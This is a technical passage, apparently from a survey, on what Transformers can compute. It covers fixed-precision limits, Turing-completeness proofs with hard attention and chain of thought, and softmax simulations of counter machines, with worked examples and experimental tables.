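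Some questions about Transformers are undecidable because attention can test polynomial conditions on letter counts. For whole-number inputs, a polynomial *p* with integer coefficients equals zero exactly when $1-p^2>0$, so a Transformer can accept the strings whose letter counts solve *p* = 0 and no others. If *x* counts the *a*'s and *y* the *b*'s, the Transformer for $x^2-2y^2-1=0$ accepts *aaabb*, since 9 − 8 − 1 = 0. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. So no algorithm can decide, for every Transformer of this kind, whether it accepts at least one string. Two attention layers are enough, because extra variables can reduce any polynomial equation to quadratic ones. The result concerns strings of unlimited length, since below a fixed length one could in principle test every string.

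Sälzer and colleagues then trained softmax encoders without positional encodings to recognize strings in which the number of *b*'s is at most the *k*-th power of the number of *a*'s, for *k* from 1 to 5. They used 500,000 training strings of up to 500 symbols. Accuracy was 99% for every *k* on new strings of the same lengths and between 94% and 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. They concluded that C-RASP captures only part of what Transformers learn efficiently.

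The experiment is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because a model could score well on these tests without multiplying any counts. For *k* = 5 and lengths between 501 and 1,000, a string belongs to the language exactly when it contains at least four *a*'s, since 3⁵ = 243 is too small and 4⁵ = 1,024 is always enough. C-RASP can express that condition. For *k* = 2, the number of *a*'s required rises only from 22 to 32 over the same lengths, so a linear function of the length approximates it closely.

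### With fixed precision, the counts disappear

The positive results so far need numerical precision that grows with string length. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) worked out exactly what Transformers can express when precision is fixed. Their networks use softmax attention, no positional encoding and a strict causal mask, under which a position attends to earlier tokens but not to itself.

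Such a network recognises exactly the languages that one can define with statements about the current symbol, "and", "not" and the operator "at some earlier position", as in "some *b* has an *a* somewhere before it". These are the languages of finite automata that never return to a state once they have left it. They exclude parity, because its automaton moves back and forth between two states. They also exclude the repetitions of *ab* and the strings that end in *b*, as well as Dyck-1, Dyck-2 and $a^nb^n$, which no finite automaton recognises.

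One half of the proof shows that attention can count only up to some threshold. The attention weights sum to about one and each is a multiple of some smallest positive number, so only a limited number of tokens can receive a nonzero weight. The network can tell apart small counts, such as two and three *a*'s, but not counts above the threshold.

The other half shows that a Transformer can still compute the operator "at some earlier position" despite rounding. A head that attends equally to all earlier *a*'s works until there are too many of them and all its weights round to zero. Li and Cotterell add a second layer that attends only to those *a*'s at which the first head still found an earlier *a*. There are never many of these, so the second layer works where the first fails, and the network combines the two answers with "or".

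Under fixed precision, hard attention that shares its weight among tied positions is exactly as expressive as softmax attention, while hard attention that selects a single position is stronger. The single-position version can, for instance, recognise repetitions of *ab* because it can look up the most recent symbol.

Li and Cotterell tested the theorem with five-layer Transformers. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500, with 15 runs per language. They also trained LSTMs, which reached 100% accuracy in at least one run on every language.

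| Language | Within the class? | Transformer, best run | Transformer, average | LSTM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | no | 83.3% | 53.6% | 86.9% |
| Parity | no | 52.1% | 50.6% | 100% |
| Repetitions of *ab* | no | 87.7% | 71.5% | 88.8% |
| Ends in *b* | no | 64.8% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Begins with *b* | yes | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Has an *a* and later a *b* | yes | 100% | 98.3% | 99.7% |

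The Transformers succeeded on the languages in the class and failed on the others, as the theorem predicts, but rounding cannot explain the failures. The models used 32-bit numbers, and Li and Cotterell note that no test string was long enough for the attention weights to round to zero. The C-RASP program for $a^nb^n$ also shows that 32-bit numbers are precise enough for the counting this language requires at length 500. The failure on $a^nb^n$ therefore suggests a problem with training rather than expressivity.

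The $a^nb^n$ test was also hard. Every invalid string was missing exactly one *a* or one *b*, so the models had to detect a difference of about 0.2% of the length after training on differences of 2.5% or more. The mask-only Transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues did better on $a^nb^nc^n$, but they had to extrapolate much less because their training strings had up to 150 symbols rather than 40. Li and Cotterell suggest that their own longer test strings explain the difference in results, but the test strings Bhattamishra and colleagues used were nearly as long.

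The table's results apply to a single pass without chain of thought. With chain of thought, parity becomes easy because the model can write down the running parity after each symbol.

| Assumptions | Parity | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 | $a^nb^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention with a single winner (Hahn) | no | no | no, but yes with bounded depth (Yao and colleagues) | yes, with suitable positional encodings |
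| Softmax, exact numbers, any positional encoding, however narrow the margin (Chiang and Cholak; Yang and Chiang) | yes | yes | not ruled out by Hahn's bound | yes |
| The same, but with a fixed margin at every length and ε > 0 (Hahn) | no, on any long string | no, near valid strings | no, near valid strings | no, near valid strings |
| Programs in C-RASP (Yang and Chiang) | no | yes | apparently not | yes |
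| Hard attention with shared ties, no mask, no positional encoding (Sälzer and colleagues) | no | no, order is invisible | no, order is invisible | no, order is invisible |
| Softmax with fixed precision, strict mask, no positional encoding (Li and Cotterell) | no | no | no | no |

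## Simulating a Turing machine with exact arithmetic

Most of the limits so far apply to a Transformer that passes its input once through its blocks and then answers. If the network can first generate output and attend to it, it can take as many steps as a problem needs. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that such a Transformer is Turing-complete when its internal numbers are exact fractions of unlimited length. Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, gave a simpler proof. (This is not the 2020 study of counter languages, which has a different second author.)

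Both proofs use the encoder-decoder, the original form of the Transformer. The encoder reads the input, and the decoder generates the output one vector at a time. Each decoder layer has two attention steps. One attends to the vectors the decoder has generated so far, and the other, called cross-attention, attends to the encoder's output.

### Recording every step of the machine

A Turing machine changes at most one cell per step, and each cell contains whatever the machine wrote there on its latest visit. A record of its writes and moves therefore determines the whole tape. Pérez and colleagues have the decoder generate one vector per machine step. The vector for step *i* contains the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the direction of its previous move.

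Their machine has a single tape that starts at cell 0 and extends to the right without end. Cell 0 is blank and the input begins in cell 1. The machine moves left or right at every step, and it begins by moving right over the input until it reaches a blank. In the following example, the input is the single letter *a*. After reading it, the machine goes back to cell 1, writes X, moves right, writes Y, moves back and reads X.

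| Step | Cell | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | blank | blank | right |
| 1 | 1 | *a* | *a* | right |
| 2 | 2 | blank | blank | left |
| 3 | 1 | *a* | X | right |
| 4 | 2 | blank | Y | left |
| 5 | 1 | X | | |

Suppose the decoder has generated the vectors for steps 0 to 4. To generate the vector for step 5, the decoder must compute the new state and the symbol in the cell the head is about to enter.

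The feed-forward part of the first decoder layer contains the machine's transition rules. It has one unit for each combination of a state and a symbol. The unit adds the entry for its state to the entry for its symbol, subtracts 1, and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The result is 1 if that combination is present and 0 otherwise. The output weights then turn each combination into a new state, a symbol to write and a move. The layer does this for every earlier step too, so the later layers have access to what the machine wrote and how it moved at steps 0 to 4.

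**The head position.** The second layer attends uniformly to all steps and averages the moves, counting a right move as +1 and a left move as −1. Here the average is (1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/5 = 1/5, which is the next head position, cell 1, divided by the number of steps so far. The construction for Dyck-1 computed bracket depth with the same kind of averaging.

**The latest visit.** The third layer looks for the last step at which the head was in this cell. Let *t* be the number of steps so far, *c* the next cell and $c_j$ the cell at step *j*. The query and the keys produce the dot product

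$$\chi_j=\frac{1}{t\,(j+1)}\left(c-c_j+\frac{1}{3\,t\,(j+1)}\right),$$

and the attention score is $-|\chi_j|$. The highest score therefore goes to the step whose dot product is closest to zero. If the cells differ, $c-c_j$ is at least 1 in size and dominates. If they are the same, only the small last term remains, and it is smallest for the most recent step. For the example, with *t* = 5 and *c* = 1, the sizes are as follows.

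| Step *j* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Size of the dot product | 0.2133 | 0.0033 | 0.0652 | 0.0008 | 0.0395 |

The head was at cell 1 in steps 1 and 3. Hard attention selects step 3, the later one, and copies the symbol written then, which is X.

The same rule also detects cells the machine has never visited. When the decoder generates the vector for step 2, the next cell is 2 and the earlier cells are 0 and 1. The dot products are 1.083 and 0.271, so attention selects step 1, the step just before. Because the machine always moves, it can't have been in the same cell one step earlier, so the cell must be new. A final feed-forward network then outputs a blank. This works because the tape extends only to the right, so every new cell is to the right of all earlier ones.

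While the machine is still reading its input, the network takes the symbol from the encoder instead. Cross-attention uses the score $-|i-j|$, where *i* and *j* are positions, so it selects the input token at the matching position. The network accepts the input if it ever generates a vector that contains an accepting state. Otherwise it may continue forever.

The network has one encoder layer and three decoder layers. Its vectors have 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 entries, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| the number of tape symbols. The example machine has four symbols and can be built with six states, so the network that simulates it has vectors with 39 entries. None of these numbers depends on the length of the input or on the running time, so this is a single model in the strict sense.

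The journal version, *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021), also requires every generated vector to come from a finite set. The construction meets this requirement because each vector contains only a state, a symbol and a direction. The example needs at most 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 different vectors. The vectors can therefore serve as tokens in a vocabulary, and the record of steps is a chain of thought in the usual sense.

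### The assumptions behind the simulation

The construction has to look up one exact step, and Pérez and colleagues call hard attention crucial for their proof in its present form. Softmax over the example's five scores would give step 3 a weight of only about 0.21 and return a blend of blank, *a*, X and Y. Multiplying the scores by a constant again fails on long enough runs, here because the differences between the scores also shrink. Jiang and colleagues later proved Turing completeness with softmax, according to the survey of earlier work in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

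The score $-|\chi_j|$ also differs from the standard one. It is highest when the query and key are perpendicular, whereas an ordinary dot product is highest when they are large and point in the same direction. Two ReLU units can compute this score from the dot product, but a standard Transformer has no such units inside its attention. The constructed network also has no layer normalisation.

The positional encoding consists of *i*, 1/*i* and 1/*i*². Pérez and colleagues require that a Turing machine can compute the encoding quickly, because an unrestricted encoding could contain the answers to problems that no algorithm can solve. These three numbers meet that condition, and they supply the fractions in the formula for $\chi_j$.

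The arithmetic must be very accurate. Suppose the machine has taken 1,000 steps and its head is near cell 500. If the two latest visits to the next cell were two steps apart, their scores differ by only about 10⁻¹⁵. The network computes these scores by subtracting two terms of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ that should cancel, and rounding to 32 bits can leave an error of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The lookup would then return the wrong step.

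Still, the number of bits grows slowly. By the same estimate, about 40 bits are enough for 1,000 steps. Strobl and colleagues report, as a corollary of the proof, that simulating *T* steps takes a number of bits proportional to log *T*. The growth is slow because the network computes only with positions, counts of moves and fractions made from them. The theorem needs unlimited precision and unlimited generation because a Turing machine may run for any number of steps.

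### Proportions, and why rounding breaks the proof

Pérez and colleagues also studied the same architecture without positional encodings. Its output then depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the input. Half the symbols in both *aabb* and *aaabbb* are *a*'s, so the network gives the same output for both. But the first string has an even number of *a*'s and the second an odd number, so no such network can recognise parity.

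Attention divides one sum over the tokens by another, so if a string contains every symbol 1.5 times as often, both sums grow by a factor of 1.5 and the quotient stays the same. This holds for both softmax and hard attention, and in every layer. Generating more output doesn't help, because the decoder receives the input only through these averages. Parity is easy with a chain of thought only if the network can look up the input symbols one after another.

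Majority depends only on the proportions of symbols, so a Transformer without positional encodings can still recognise it by averaging, as in the *aab* example, although no finite automaton can. The same Transformer fails on parity, which a finite automaton recognises with only two states.

The invariance fails if every input contains a marker token exactly once, because the token's share of the input then determines the input's length. The start token provides the length in this way in the Transformers for C-RASP.

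Pérez and colleagues use this invariance to show that Transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete. With a fixed number of bits, a positional encoding can take only finitely many values, so it amounts to a larger alphabet in which each symbol carries one of finitely many labels. If the labels alternate between + and −, for example, half the tokens in both *aa* and *aaaa* are *a* with a plus and half are *a* with a minus, so the network gives the same answer for both strings.

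Proportions alone are not enough for every encoding, because an encoding could give the first position its own label, which would work like a marker token. But the order of tokens with the same label still has no effect, so swapping two symbols whose positions share a label leaves the output unchanged. For some *n*, a position in the first half of $a^nb^n$ shares its label with one in the second half. Otherwise, each of the groups of positions 2, 3 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on would need a label that had not occurred before, and the labels would run out. Swapping the *a* and the *b* at the two positions that share a label gives an invalid string that the network can't distinguish from the valid one. The network therefore can't recognise $a^nb^n$, which a machine with one counter can, so it is far from Turing-complete.

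This argument applies only to encoders without a mask, because a mask gives decoders information about the order of their input. Brösamle and Eckstein's low-precision networks get around the limit by growing with the running time. The argument explains an apparent disagreement. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues argued in 2018 that the Transformer needed additional features to learn general procedures. Pérez and colleagues point out that this does not contradict their theorem, because Dehghani and colleagues assumed fixed precision.

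### Storing the tape in the digits of one number

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal show that a Transformer can simulate a recurrent network, and rely on an older theorem to get from there to a Turing machine. At each token, a recurrent network updates its memory vector *h* by the rule $h_t=g(W_h h_{t-1}+W_x x_t+b)$, where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token and *g* is a feed-forward network. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such networks are Turing-complete, even with a fixed number of units, if their numbers are exact.

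Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape at the head into two stacks. The left stack contains the cells to the left of the head, and the right stack contains the head's cell and everything to its right. In both, the cell nearest the head is on top. The machine can read, remove or add symbols only at the top of a stack. To move the head right, it moves the top symbol of the right stack to the top of the left stack.

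Each stack is a single number between 0 and 1. The construction writes the stack as digits after the point in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The string 100110 has the digits 3, 1, 1, 3, 3, 1 and becomes

$$x=\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{4^2}+\frac{1}{4^3}+\frac{3}{4^4}+\frac{3}{4^5}+\frac{1}{4^6}=\frac{3453}{4096}\approx 0.843 .$$

The network reads the top symbol by computing σ(4*x* − 2), where σ clamps a number to the range from 0 to 1. Here 4*x* − 2 is about 1.37, so the result is 1, which is correct. If the top symbol were 0, *x* would lie between 1/4 and 1/2, so 4*x* − 2 would be at most zero and the result would be 0.

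To remove the top symbol, the network multiplies the stack's number by 4 and subtracts the first digit. In the example this gives 3.372 − 3 = 0.372, which has the digits 1, 1, 3, 3, 1 and so stands for 00110. To put a 1 on top, the network divides by 4 and adds 3/4, and to put a 0 on top it divides by 4 and adds 1/4. The digits 0 and 2 never occur, so there is a gap between the numbers for stacks with 0 on top and those for stacks with 1 on top. The clamping function is continuous, and the gap lets it go from 0 to 1 without returning a value in between for any stack.

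The recurrent network needs 10*m* + 30 units to simulate a two-stack machine with *m* states, however long the tape becomes. A six-state machine therefore needs 90 units.

The recurrent network needs arbitrary precision because it stores the machine's entire memory in a few numbers. Each symbol takes up one base-4 digit, or two bits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 bits for its digits, so it can hold about 12 symbols, and a 64-bit number can hold 26. With two stacks, a 32-bit network can store at most 24 symbols of tape, and only when the head is in the middle. If the network adds a symbol to a full stack, rounding destroys the symbol at the bottom. A tape of 1,000 symbols takes about 2,000 bits, whereas the record of 1,000 steps in the other proof needs numbers of about 40 bits.

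### A Transformer that imitates a recurrent network

Bhattamishra and colleagues need only one attention head, one encoder layer and one decoder layer. At step *t*, the decoder generates a vector containing the recurrent network's memory $h_t$ and the number *t* + 1. Cross-attention uses this number to fetch the next input token, with the same score $-|i-j|$ as before. The feed-forward layer then computes $h_{t+1}$ from the memory and the new token, just as the recurrent network would. After the end of the input, cross-attention keeps returning the end marker, and the simulated machine keeps running.

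In this construction, the decoder's attention over its own earlier vectors does nothing, and the latest vector holds the network's entire memory. That vector contains numbers of unlimited length, so it cannot be a token from a finite vocabulary. The proof therefore does not meet the condition that Pérez and colleagues added in their journal version, and it implies little about a language model that passes only tokens from one step to the next.

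Their other theorem removes the positional encoding and uses the ordinary dot product as the score. A mask in the encoder and in cross-attention lets step *t* attend only to the input up to position *t*. The decoder must find the symbol at position *t* without positional information, which it does by comparing each symbol's share of the visible input before and after that symbol appears. For example, let the input be a start marker followed by *aba*. Just before the last *a*, the marker, *a* and *b* each make up 1/3 of the visible input. Afterwards, *a* makes up 1/2 and the other two make up 1/4 each. Only the share of the newest symbol has risen, so the network attends to all visible tokens with that symbol. They all have the same value vector, so their average is exactly the vector it needs. The marker ensures that a repeated symbol's share still increases, since without it the share of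 *a* in *aaa* would stay at 1.

Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that Transformers and recurrent networks recognise the same languages, and that any difference in their performance must come from learning. This conclusion holds only with exact numbers and unlimited generation. The class of languages that Li and Cotterell describe for Transformers with rounded numbers and a single pass does not contain parity, which a recurrent network can track with a single bit.

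### Which parts the network cannot do without

Because this construction is simple, Bhattamishra and colleagues could ask which parts of a Transformer are needed for Turing completeness. Cross-attention is necessary because the decoder has no other access to the input, and the decoder's feed-forward layer is necessary because it does the computing. Most other parts are dispensable. For instance, the decoder's attention over its own vectors can be removed as long as the residual connection around it stays.

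According to their proof, the residual connection around cross-attention is necessary. It adds the decoder's own vector to what cross-attention returns. Without it, the feed-forward layer receives only an average of encoder vectors. Under hard attention, this is an equal-weighted average over some non-empty set of the *n* input tokens. There are $2^n-1$ such sets, so the network can generate at most $2^n-1$ different outputs, and only one if there is a single input token. Given a small enough number Δ, it therefore cannot generate the sequence 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on up to 1.

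Counting outputs shows that a network without this connection can't generate certain sequences of numbers, but it doesn't show that the network would fail to recognise some language. The task in the proof requires an unlimited supply of different outputs. But the simulation by Pérez and colleagues uses only a fixed number of different vectors, such as the 72 in the example, and $2^n-1$ exceeds any fixed number once the input is long enough.

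Bhattamishra and colleagues tested the connection on two artificial tasks, using networks with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one head. In the copying task, the network had to reproduce sentences of 5 to 12 words. In the counting task, it received a number between 0 and 100 and had to generate the next five. They also trained translation models with up to four layers. The table gives BLEU scores, where 100 is a perfect match.

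| | Copying | Counting | German to English | English to Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.9 | 28.8 |
| Without the residual connection around cross-attention | 99.7 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 21.8 |
| Without the residual connection around the decoder's attention to itself | 99.7 | 99.8 | 30.6 | 27.2 |

Given the number 42, the network without the connection around cross-attention output 27 five times, as the proof predicts for a single input token. This result does not depend on hard attention, because any weighted average of one vector is that vector. Removing the connection hardly affects copying, since each output word depends on one input word and not on the words before it. It affects translation more than copying but less than the number task, because a model can do much of translation by mapping words one by one but also has to take into account what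 it has already written.

Another experiment tested two networks on copying sentences longer than the 12 words seen in training. One network had only masks, and the other had absolute positional encodings. The network with encodings had learned to end every sentence at the thirteenth token, so it never produced a longer one. The network with masks did clearly better, although its accuracy also fell at the greatest lengths. The two architectures are equally expressive in theory, so the difference comes from training, as it did with the counter languages.

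### Decoder-only models with logarithmic precision

Language models are usually decoders without a separate encoder, and they use layer normalisation. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the record of machine steps to this design in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They let the number of bits of precision grow in proportion to log(*n* + *t*), where *n* is the length of the input and *t* the number of generated tokens. Each token records the state the machine enters, the symbols it writes and its moves, so the network again reconstructs the tape from a list of changes.

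They could not use the position *i* as an input, because layer normalisation prevents a network from representing numbers that grow without limit. Without it, the network has the head position only as a fraction, such as 1/4 at one token and 1/6 at another, and it has to detect that both stand for cell 1. As in the Dyck-1 network with a start token, normalisation can remove the changing denominator. At token *i*, the network normalises the four numbers

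$$\left(\frac{c}{i},\ \frac{1}{i},\ -\frac{c}{i},\ -\frac{1}{i}\right),$$

where *c* is the head position and the start token supplies 1/*i*. The result is a vector of length 1 that depends only on *c*. Cell 1 always becomes (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), at any token. Cell 2 becomes about (0.632, 0.316, −0.632, −0.316). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 if they differ, for example 0.949 for cells 1 and 2. Hard attention can therefore find the earlier tokens with the same cell. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the layer-norm hash. A second hash, computed from a quantity that decreases along the sequence, makes attention choose the most recent match.

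The dot product for neighbouring cells near *c* falls short of 1 by about $1/(2c^4)$, so neighbours become harder to tell apart as *c* grows. At cell 1,000 the difference is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which takes about 41 bits to represent. The number of bits grows in proportion to log *c*, as the theorem allows. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, neighbouring cells would become indistinguishable around cell 50.

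The construction still differs from practice in three ways. It uses hard attention, it uses a mask that hides each token from itself, and it normalises selected parts of a vector separately, whereas a standard block normalises the whole vector at once. However, it needs no positional encoding and uses the ordinary dot product.

### Generated tokens as running time

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a Turing machine takes at most *t*(*n*) steps on inputs of length *n*, and *t* grows no faster than a polynomial, then a Transformer of fixed size can simulate it. The Transformer generates a chain of thought of *t*(*n*) tokens, one per step of the machine, plus the tokens for the output.

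A Turing machine can also simulate a Transformer, which limits what the Transformer can compute. To generate a token, the network attends to up to *n* + *t* earlier positions, so simulating the whole run takes about $(n+t)^2$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors. If the machine stores only the generated tokens and recomputes everything else, it needs memory proportional to *t* + log *n*. These limits do not depend on the special assumptions about attention and normalisation.

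| Generated tokens | What is possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | majority and other counting tasks | constant-depth circuits with majority gates |
| Proportional to log *n* | no problem known for which they help | memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | every regular language, every counter language | memory proportional to *n*, time about *n*² |
| Proportional to *n*² | whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links | memory proportional to *n*², time about *n*⁴ |
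| Any polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time | the same |

The first row covers models that answer in a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta write that essentially all known results put such Transformers within the circuit class TC⁰. A TC⁰ circuit, like a Transformer, has the same number of layers for every input length. Most experts believe, but nobody has proved, that TC⁰ does not contain all regular languages. If they are right, there are finite automata that no single-pass Transformer with logarithmic precision can simulate, but that a Transformer can simulate if it generates a linear number of tokens.

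Finite automata are the simplest example of why the generated tokens help. To compute the parity of the string 0110, the network generates the starting state, even, followed by the state after each symbol, which gives even, odd, even and even. To generate each later state, it needs only the previous state and the next input symbol, which it finds with the layer-norm hash. The same approach works for every counter language, including those whose machines reset their counters, and uses about as many generated tokens as there are input symbols.

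The last row was, to Merrill and Sabharwal's knowledge, the first exact match between a type of Transformer and a standard class in complexity theory. But simulating an algorithm that takes *n*² steps on an input of 1,000 tokens requires generating a million tokens. By the end, each new token attends to about a million earlier ones, and the whole run computes about 5 × 10¹¹ attention scores per head and layer. Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large Transformer is likely to be impractical. They also stress that their constructions do not show that a model can learn to use intermediate tokens well.

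There is little room to improve the correspondence in theory, because simulating more than about *t* log *t* machine steps with *t* tokens, or lowering the memory limit by more than a factor of log *t*, would settle long-standing questions about how time and memory are related.

In all these theorems the weights depend on the machine, so each algorithm has its own Transformer. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) shows that one fixed Transformer is enough if the prompt describes the program. With a number of tokens proportional to *t*, it can compute anything that a two-tape machine computes in *t* steps. For machines with more tapes, the number is proportional to *t* log *t*, where the logarithmic factor is about 20 for a million steps.

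## Simulating a counter machine with softmax attention

The Turing-machine simulations that record every step need hard attention to look up one exact earlier token. Sharpened softmax is not a workable substitute because the scores are too close together. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the scores would need to be multiplied by about nine trillion for softmax to put 99% of the weight on the correct one of two neighbouring cells near cell 1,000. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that this multiplier would have to grow with the context length, so no single set of weights would work at every length.

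Jiang and colleagues avoid the search by replacing the Turing machine with a counter machine, which is just as powerful and whose memory a Transformer can reconstruct by averaging. They do not show that softmax can imitate hard attention in general, which Sälzer and colleagues describe as a major open problem.

### Minsky's theorem

The counter machines in this proof work like those that define the counter languages, but they may take any number of steps. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

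The usual proof stores the tape as numbers. As in Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network, it splits the tape at the head into two stacks. If the tape symbols are 0 and 1, each stack becomes a whole number in binary, with the top of the stack as the last digit and an extra 1 in front to preserve leading zeros. For example, the stack 01 becomes 101, which is 5.

To put a 1 on top, the machine must turn 5 (101 in binary) into 11 (1011). It cannot double a counter in one step, so it subtracts 1 from the counter and adds 2 to an empty spare counter, five times. The spare counter then holds 10, and adding 1 gives 11. To remove the top symbol, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from the counter and adds 1 to the empty spare counter until the first counter holds 0 or 1, which is the symbol removed. Two stacks can therefore be simulated with three counters, one for each stack and one spare. Two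 counters are enough if one of them stores the three values *x*, *y* and *z* as the number $2^x3^y5^z$.

Jiang and colleagues use a version of the counter machine in which the input is already in the counters at the start. One counter for each letter of the alphabet holds the number of times that letter occurs, and the machine has three more counters for the computation.

### One token for each transition

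The Transformer's chain of thought lists the machine's transitions, with one generated token for each. The latest token therefore determines the machine's state. The value of counter *i* is

$$t_i=\#a_i+\sum_{\rho}u_\rho(i)\cdot\#\rho ,$$

where $\#a_i$ is the number of times the letter $a_i$ occurs in the input, $\#\rho$ is the number of times the token for transition ρ has occurred so far, and $u_\rho(i)$ is the amount that ρ adds to counter *i*. The sum runs over all transitions. For the three extra counters, the first term is missing.

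Every earlier step contributes to this sum regardless of order, so the network can compute it with uniform attention, which treats all earlier tokens alike. On a tape, the network would have to find the latest write, because a new symbol erases the old one. To choose the next token, the network generates the transition τ′ if the latest transition led to the state where τ′ starts and the counters pass the test that τ′ requires. Both conditions are statements about counts, so one can write them in C-RASP, the language of counting programs.

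A counter machine with two states can decide parity, which C-RASP cannot express without a chain of thought. The counter starts at the number of *a*'s. In the starting state, if the counter is positive, transition τ0 subtracts 2 and stays in the same state. If the counter is zero, transition τ1 moves to the accepting state. A single attention head can compute the counter divided by the sequence length by giving each *a* the value +1, each τ0 the value −2 and every other token the value 0.

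| Text so far | Counter | Output of the head | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aaaa* | 4 | 1 | τ0 |
| *aaaa* τ0 | 2 | 2/5 | τ0 |
| *aaaa* τ0 τ0 | 0 | 0 | τ1, accept |
| *aaa* | 3 | 1 | τ0 |
| *aaa* τ0 | 1 | 1/4 | τ0 |
| *aaa* τ0 τ0 | −1 | −1/5 | none, reject |

On *aaa* the counter drops from 1 to −1. Because −1 is neither positive nor zero, no rule applies and the network rejects the string. Other letters in the input do not affect the result because their value is 0.

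Loops like this one let C-RASP check nonlinear conditions on counts. To check that *k* = *i* · *j* in a string of the form $a^ib^jc^k$, a machine can remove one *a* at a time. For each *a*, it moves the count of *b*'s from one counter to another, one unit at a time, and subtracts one *c* for each unit moved. On *aabbbcccccc*, removing the two *a*'s takes the number of *c*'s from 6 to 3 to 0, so the machine accepts.

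Sälzer and colleagues had proved a weaker kind of universality for softmax Transformers that answer in a single pass. For every counting property that a Turing machine recognises, there is a Transformer with two attention layers such that a string *w* has the property exactly when the Transformer accepts *w* followed by some string of extra letters. For example, a string of *n* *a*'s has composite length exactly when one can append *x* *b*'s and *y* *c*'s with (*x* + 2)(*y* + 2) = *n*, where *x* and *y* may be zero. For *aaaaaa*, a single *c* is enough, because (0 + 2)(1 + 2) = 6. Someone outside the network has to find the extra letters, whereas the network in Jiang and colleagues' construction generates them itself.

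### Which languages the method reaches

The counters start with the number of times each letter occurs, so the simulation works directly for languages in which the order of the letters doesn't matter. For every such language that a Turing machine can recognise, Jiang and colleagues construct a C-RASP program with a chain of thought, and hence a softmax Transformer. Order never matters when the alphabet has only one letter, so softmax Transformers are Turing-complete over one-letter alphabets.

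The result extends to letter-bounded languages, in which all the *a*'s come first, then all the *b*'s, and so on. The program adds to each of its rules the condition that no letter comes after one that belongs later. Once the order is fixed, the letter counts determine the whole string.

The method does not work for all languages. Jiang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program recognises the palindromes over two letters, however long its chain of thought. Suppose a program with ten counting operations reads strings of 200 letters. From position 101 on, the program can use only ten numbers between 0 and 100 from the first half. These numbers have at most 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, combinations, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible first halves, so two different halves *u* and *v* must produce the same ten numbers. The program then treats *u* followed by the reverse of *u* exactly like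 *v* followed by the reverse of *u*, and generates the same tokens after both, although only the first string is a palindrome. Programs with more counting operations fail in the same way on longer strings.

This limit comes from C-RASP, which can only count, and not from the lack of a positional encoding. Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder has no positional encoding either, but its hard attention can look up individual positions. It is Turing-complete, so it can recognise palindromes.

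### An encoding that turns a word into numbers

To reach all languages, Jiang and colleagues use a relative positional encoding that adds a bonus to the attention score of connected pairs of positions. A head can then restrict its counting to the positions connected to its own. Deleting everything up to and including the first zero from the left in the binary form of *j* leaves a pattern, and position *j* is connected to position *i* if the *i*-th digit of the pattern is 1. For example, 107 is 1101011 in binary, which leaves 1011, so position 107 is connected to positions 1, 3 and 4. Any number of 1s can precede the first zero, so infinitely many positions share each pattern. Positions 43 and 235 also have the pattern 1011.

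The program uses this to convert the input into numbers before the counter machine starts. With the input *aab*, it works as follows.

1. The program appends filler tokens until the pattern of the current length marks exactly the positions of the *a*'s, which are 1 and 2. This first happens at length 11, which is 1011 in binary and has the pattern 11.
2. It writes a marker token at position 12. From then on, it can recover the number 11 by counting the tokens before the marker.
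3. It appends a different filler until the pattern marks exactly the position of the *b*, which is 3. This happens at length 17, which is 10001 and has the pattern 001. A second marker goes to position 18.

The word *aab* is encoded as the pair (11, 17), and the counter machine starts with these numbers in its counters. Decoding the word is an ordinary computation, so the machine can do it. With this encoding, softmax Transformers recognise every language that a Turing machine recognises.

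The published proof contains a small error in this procedure. It assumes that the patterns for all letters are as long as the word, so that the pattern for *a* in *aab* would be 110. But the program compares only the positions marked 1, so it stops at 11. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their proof with a machine that recognises words ending in *b* by testing whether the first number is even. This machine would reject *aab*, because 11 is odd. The theorem still holds, since the 1s in the patterns show which letter stands at each position, and a counter machine can supply the missing zeros.

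The same encoding works for every Turing machine, and it's easy to compute, so it can't contain the answers to hard problems in advance. Relative encodings used in practice depend only on the distance between two positions, but this one doesn't. It connects position 107 to position 4 but not position 108 to position 5, although the distance is the same.

Conversion also takes many tokens. The pattern for the last letter of a word with *m* letters must have at least *m* digits, and the first position with such a pattern is above $2^{m+1}$. Converting a 20-letter word therefore takes more than two million tokens before the machine takes its first step.

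### The price of the simulation

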